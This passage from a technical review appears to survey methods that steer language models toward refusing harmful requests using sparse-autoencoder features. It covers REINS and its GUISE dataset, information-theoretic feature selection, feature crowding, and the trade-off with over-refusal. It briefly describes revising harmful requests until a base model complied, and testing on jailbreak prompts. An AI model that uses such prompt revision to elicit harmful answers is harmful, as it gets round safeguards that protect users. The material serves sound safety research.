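*REINS*, by Ding, Xu and colleagues, starts from the idea that a refusal feature may be too weak if the model is already likely to give a harmful answer. Their method therefore both strengthens refusal features and suppresses the features that support the harmful answer.

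To test it, the researchers created GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests in misleading contexts, each paired with a safe request on a similar subject. When Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without chat training, didn't give a harmful answer to a harmful request, they revised the request and tried again. The model gave harmful answers to about 90% of the final set, partly because the researchers had adapted the set to it.

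#### How the method works

The method first has the unsteered model generate up to 32 tokens of its answer. It then estimates how much each SAE feature supports this opening by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the opening's log probability. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it picks 12 features from the middle and later layers. The model then generates a new answer with those features set to zero throughout. Because the features are selected separately for each prompt, the method can respond to the particular harmful answer the model was about to give.

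The refusal features stay the same for every prompt. Ding and colleagues find them by comparing a feature's average activation on written refusals with its average on neutral answers and on the model's own answers to harmful requests:

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{refusal}} - \max\left(\bar z_j^{\,\text{neutral}},\, \bar z_j^{\,\text{harmful answer}}\right).$$

For example, a feature with averages of 4, 1 and 3 scores 1. Another with averages of 3, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 2.5 and ranks higher, although it is less active on refusals. The subtraction removes features that respond to answers in general. The final ranking also depends on a feature's layer and the kind of text that activates it. Ding and colleagues kept only two refusal features for the 4-billion-parameter model and strengthened them during the first eight tokens of the answer.

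Another version adds a gate that turns on steering only for some prompts. It averages the SAE features over the prompt, then computes the cosine similarity between that average and the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, using the 256 features that differ most. Steering turns on if the similarity is high enough.

#### Results

Ding and colleagues used two thirds of GUISE to choose features and settings, and the rest for testing. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10, and IFEval measures how often a model follows precise instructions.

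| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | No steering | Always steered | Steered if the gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Harmful requests refused | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Paired safe requests refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| IFEval instructions followed | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |

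Without the gate, the method has the same problem as earlier steering methods. Refusals of safe requests rise sixfold, and the scores for conversation and following instructions fall by about half. MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by less than five points, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed most of the damage.

The two kinds of feature appear to have different effects. Strengthening only the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Suppressing only the harmful-answer features turned many harmful answers into harmless ones that were not refusals.

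The comparison with earlier methods is less convincing. Ding and colleagues attribute one baseline to O'Brien and colleagues, but it suppresses features that distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. Because harm features help trigger refusal, suppressing them could make a model more willing to comply. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, this baseline raised the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 67%. The other baselines also use SAEs, so the paper does not compare its method with a dense direction or a system prompt.

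With the same refusal features and settings, REINS reduced harmful answers to below 7% on AdvBench and two other benchmarks. This is good evidence that the steering works beyond GUISE, though the test covered only harmful requests. The method worked less well in Gemma 3 1B, a chat model, where harmful answers fell from 82% to 52%, refusals rose from 3% to 21%, and 8% of outputs were unusable.

#### How much the gate contributes

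Most of the selectivity comes from the gate, which opened on 99.3% of the harmful test requests and 4.3% of the safe requests paired with them. A simpler system could use the same gate and send a fixed refusal whenever it opened. The table compares the two systems on the test set's 300 pairs of harmful and safe requests. The fixed-refusal figures are calculated from the gate's opening rates.

| | Steered if the gate opens | Fixed refusal if the gate opens |
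|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 188 | about 298 |
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 80 | at most 2 |
| Safe requests refused | 14 | at most 24 |

The fixed refusal would prevent nearly all the remaining harmful answers but would add up to ten mistaken refusals. Steering would be better only if those mistaken refusals mattered more than the 80 harmful answers.

The gate's accuracy may also depend on GUISE. In most of the printed examples, the harmful request is a detailed task and its safe partner is a short question, so the gate could be detecting style as well as harm. Smith and colleagues had to remove the same kind of flaw from their data. A harder test would use safe prompts that closely resemble harmful ones and come from another source, such as XSTest.

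The SAEs' training data was also unusual, with about 14% of the tokens coming from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rest from the Pile. Ding and colleagues did not train SAEs on the Pile alone, so it is unclear whether the method depends on the safety data.

### Choosing features by their effect on other features

The methods described so far mostly look for features tied to refusal or harm. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) instead looks for directions that should shift the overall pattern of active features from one typical of harmful replies to one typical of safe replies.

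The method starts with 7,916 harmful and 7,916 safe replies to the same 3,958 prompts. For each feature, it measures how often the feature is active on harmful replies ($p_A$) and on safe ones ($p_B$). The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how well the feature distinguishes the two groups:

$$J_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

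A feature active on 20% of harmful replies and 80% of safe ones has a divergence of about 0.28 bits. A feature equally common in both groups has a divergence of zero.

The next step is to estimate how adding a steering vector *v* would change each feature's probability of being active. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta p_i \propto p_i(1-p_i)\,(w_i \cdot v),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. For the same push, a feature active half the time changes about 13 times as much as one active 2% of the time. The method adds features to the steering vector one by one, choosing those that should move the whole pattern fastest towards safe replies. A feature can therefore rank highly because its direction affects many others, even if it is about equally common in harmful and safe replies.

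In the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, four of the ten most influential features responded to safety-related content or to phrases for agreeing and declining. The other six, including the top two, responded to phrases that limit the scope of an answer or address the user politely, such as "Thank you for sharing". A search for features labelled as harm or refusal would probably have missed these six.

These six features may help produce refusals, or they may just reflect how the safe replies were worded. The model that wrote the replies had different system prompts for the harmful and safe ones, which could have made the replies differ in style. Morise steered with all ten features together, so the experiment does not show what the six contribute.

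The test used 100 jailbreak prompts from three collections not used for feature selection. A language model rated the replies for harmlessness from 0 to 5. The average was 4.86 with this method, compared with 4.47 to 4.79 for the unsteered model and the other methods tested. The same language model had labeled replies as harmful or safe during feature selection, so the features may partly reflect how it labels replies.

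The test included no harmless prompts. A model that refused everything could score close to 5 for both harmlessness and fluency, so these results provide no evidence of selective refusal. The safety comparison also did not include a dense vector.

### Predicting which features are easy to steer

Finding a good feature usually means trying many at several strengths. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights could narrow the search. For each feature, they measured the smallest steering strength that raised refusals by ten percentage points:

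$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : R(\alpha) - R(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where *R* is the share of test prompts refused. They then compared α* with how crowded the feature's surroundings were, measured as its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest feature directions.

Features in crowded regions generally needed less steering. The relationship was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with a rank correlation of −0.55 (−1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needed less steering). It was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2, and absent at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict which of the responsive features needed less steering. Even in Gemma, crowding helped to rank features but could not predict the strength each one needed.

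This probably happens because steering along one direction also pushes along similar ones, as in the earlier example of the refusal and weapons features. When neighbouring features also promote refusal, a smaller push is enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features aligned about 3.4 times as closely with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features did.

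A feature that is easy to steer is not necessarily selective. Steering a feature that overlaps with its neighbours could cause side effects if those neighbours affect other behaviour, but Khan and colleagues did not measure this. They also selected and tested features on prompts from the same safety benchmark. In Llama, all 300 selected features raised refusals by ten points at some steering strength, but they did not compare these with random features, so it is unclear how much of the increase was specific to refusal.

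Liu and colleagues use neighbouring features deliberately. They start with a ranked list twice as long as the number of features they want. They take features from the top and add each one's nearest neighbours from the list until they have enough. A neighbour's weight depends on its similarity to the closest top-ranked feature:

$$z'_i = z_i \max_{j \in C} \cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where *C* is the set of top-ranked features. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.4 therefore keeps 40% of its original steering strength.

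Unlike most of the other studies, theirs included dense baselines. This table gives the share of non-toxic outputs:

| Steering method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Dense difference of means | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Linear probe direction | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| SAE features, four ranking methods | 72.3–80.8% | 71.3–73.8% |
| The same with neighbours added | 74.5–85.3% | 73.3–75.5% |

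The SAE methods beat both dense directions in both models, and the features came from a different dataset than the test prompts. However, Liu and colleagues chose the number of features using steering results on the same tasks, and tuned the number of neighbours separately. They describe no similar search for the dense directions. In Gemma 3 12B, adding neighbours improved the toxicity results by less than one point.

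Features with similar directions can also have different meanings. One top-ranked feature concerned differing values in relationships, and one of its closest neighbours concerned programming errors. Adding neighbours could therefore introduce unrelated behaviour that tests of toxicity and fluency might not reveal. Nobody has tested whether the method improves refusal steering or increases over-refusal.

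### The remaining trade-off

Over-refusal is avoidable when steering with SAE features, but steering on every prompt still tends to cause it. A gate reduces over-refusal by leaving most harmless prompts unsteered, so the result depends on how well the gate detects harmful prompts.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests like those in GUISE, 10 of them harmful. The unsteered Qwen model would answer about 9 of the harmful requests harmfully and refuse about 36 of the 990 safe ones. Gated REINS would reduce the harmful answers to about 3 and increase the refusals of safe requests to about 46. Constantly clamping O'Brien and colleagues' strongest feature would cause hundreds of extra refusals, a much worse tradeoff, although the models and prompts are different.

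Lowering the gate's threshold would catch more harmful requests but also steer on more harmless ones. Stronger steering might prevent more harmful answers, but would do more damage whenever it was applied to a harmless request by mistake. A better detector could catch more harmful requests while steering on fewer harmless ones, and it need not use an SAE, since Smith and colleagues' linear probe did better than their SAE probes.

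The case for feature steering would be stronger if steering worked better than other ways of responding to the same flagged prompts. Researchers could compare a refusal feature with a dense direction, an added safety instruction and a fixed refusal, using the same gate and amount of tuning for each. The test prompts would need to come from sources not used for selection. They would also need to include harmless requests that the gate flags by mistake, because steering might be gentler than a fixed refusal on those.
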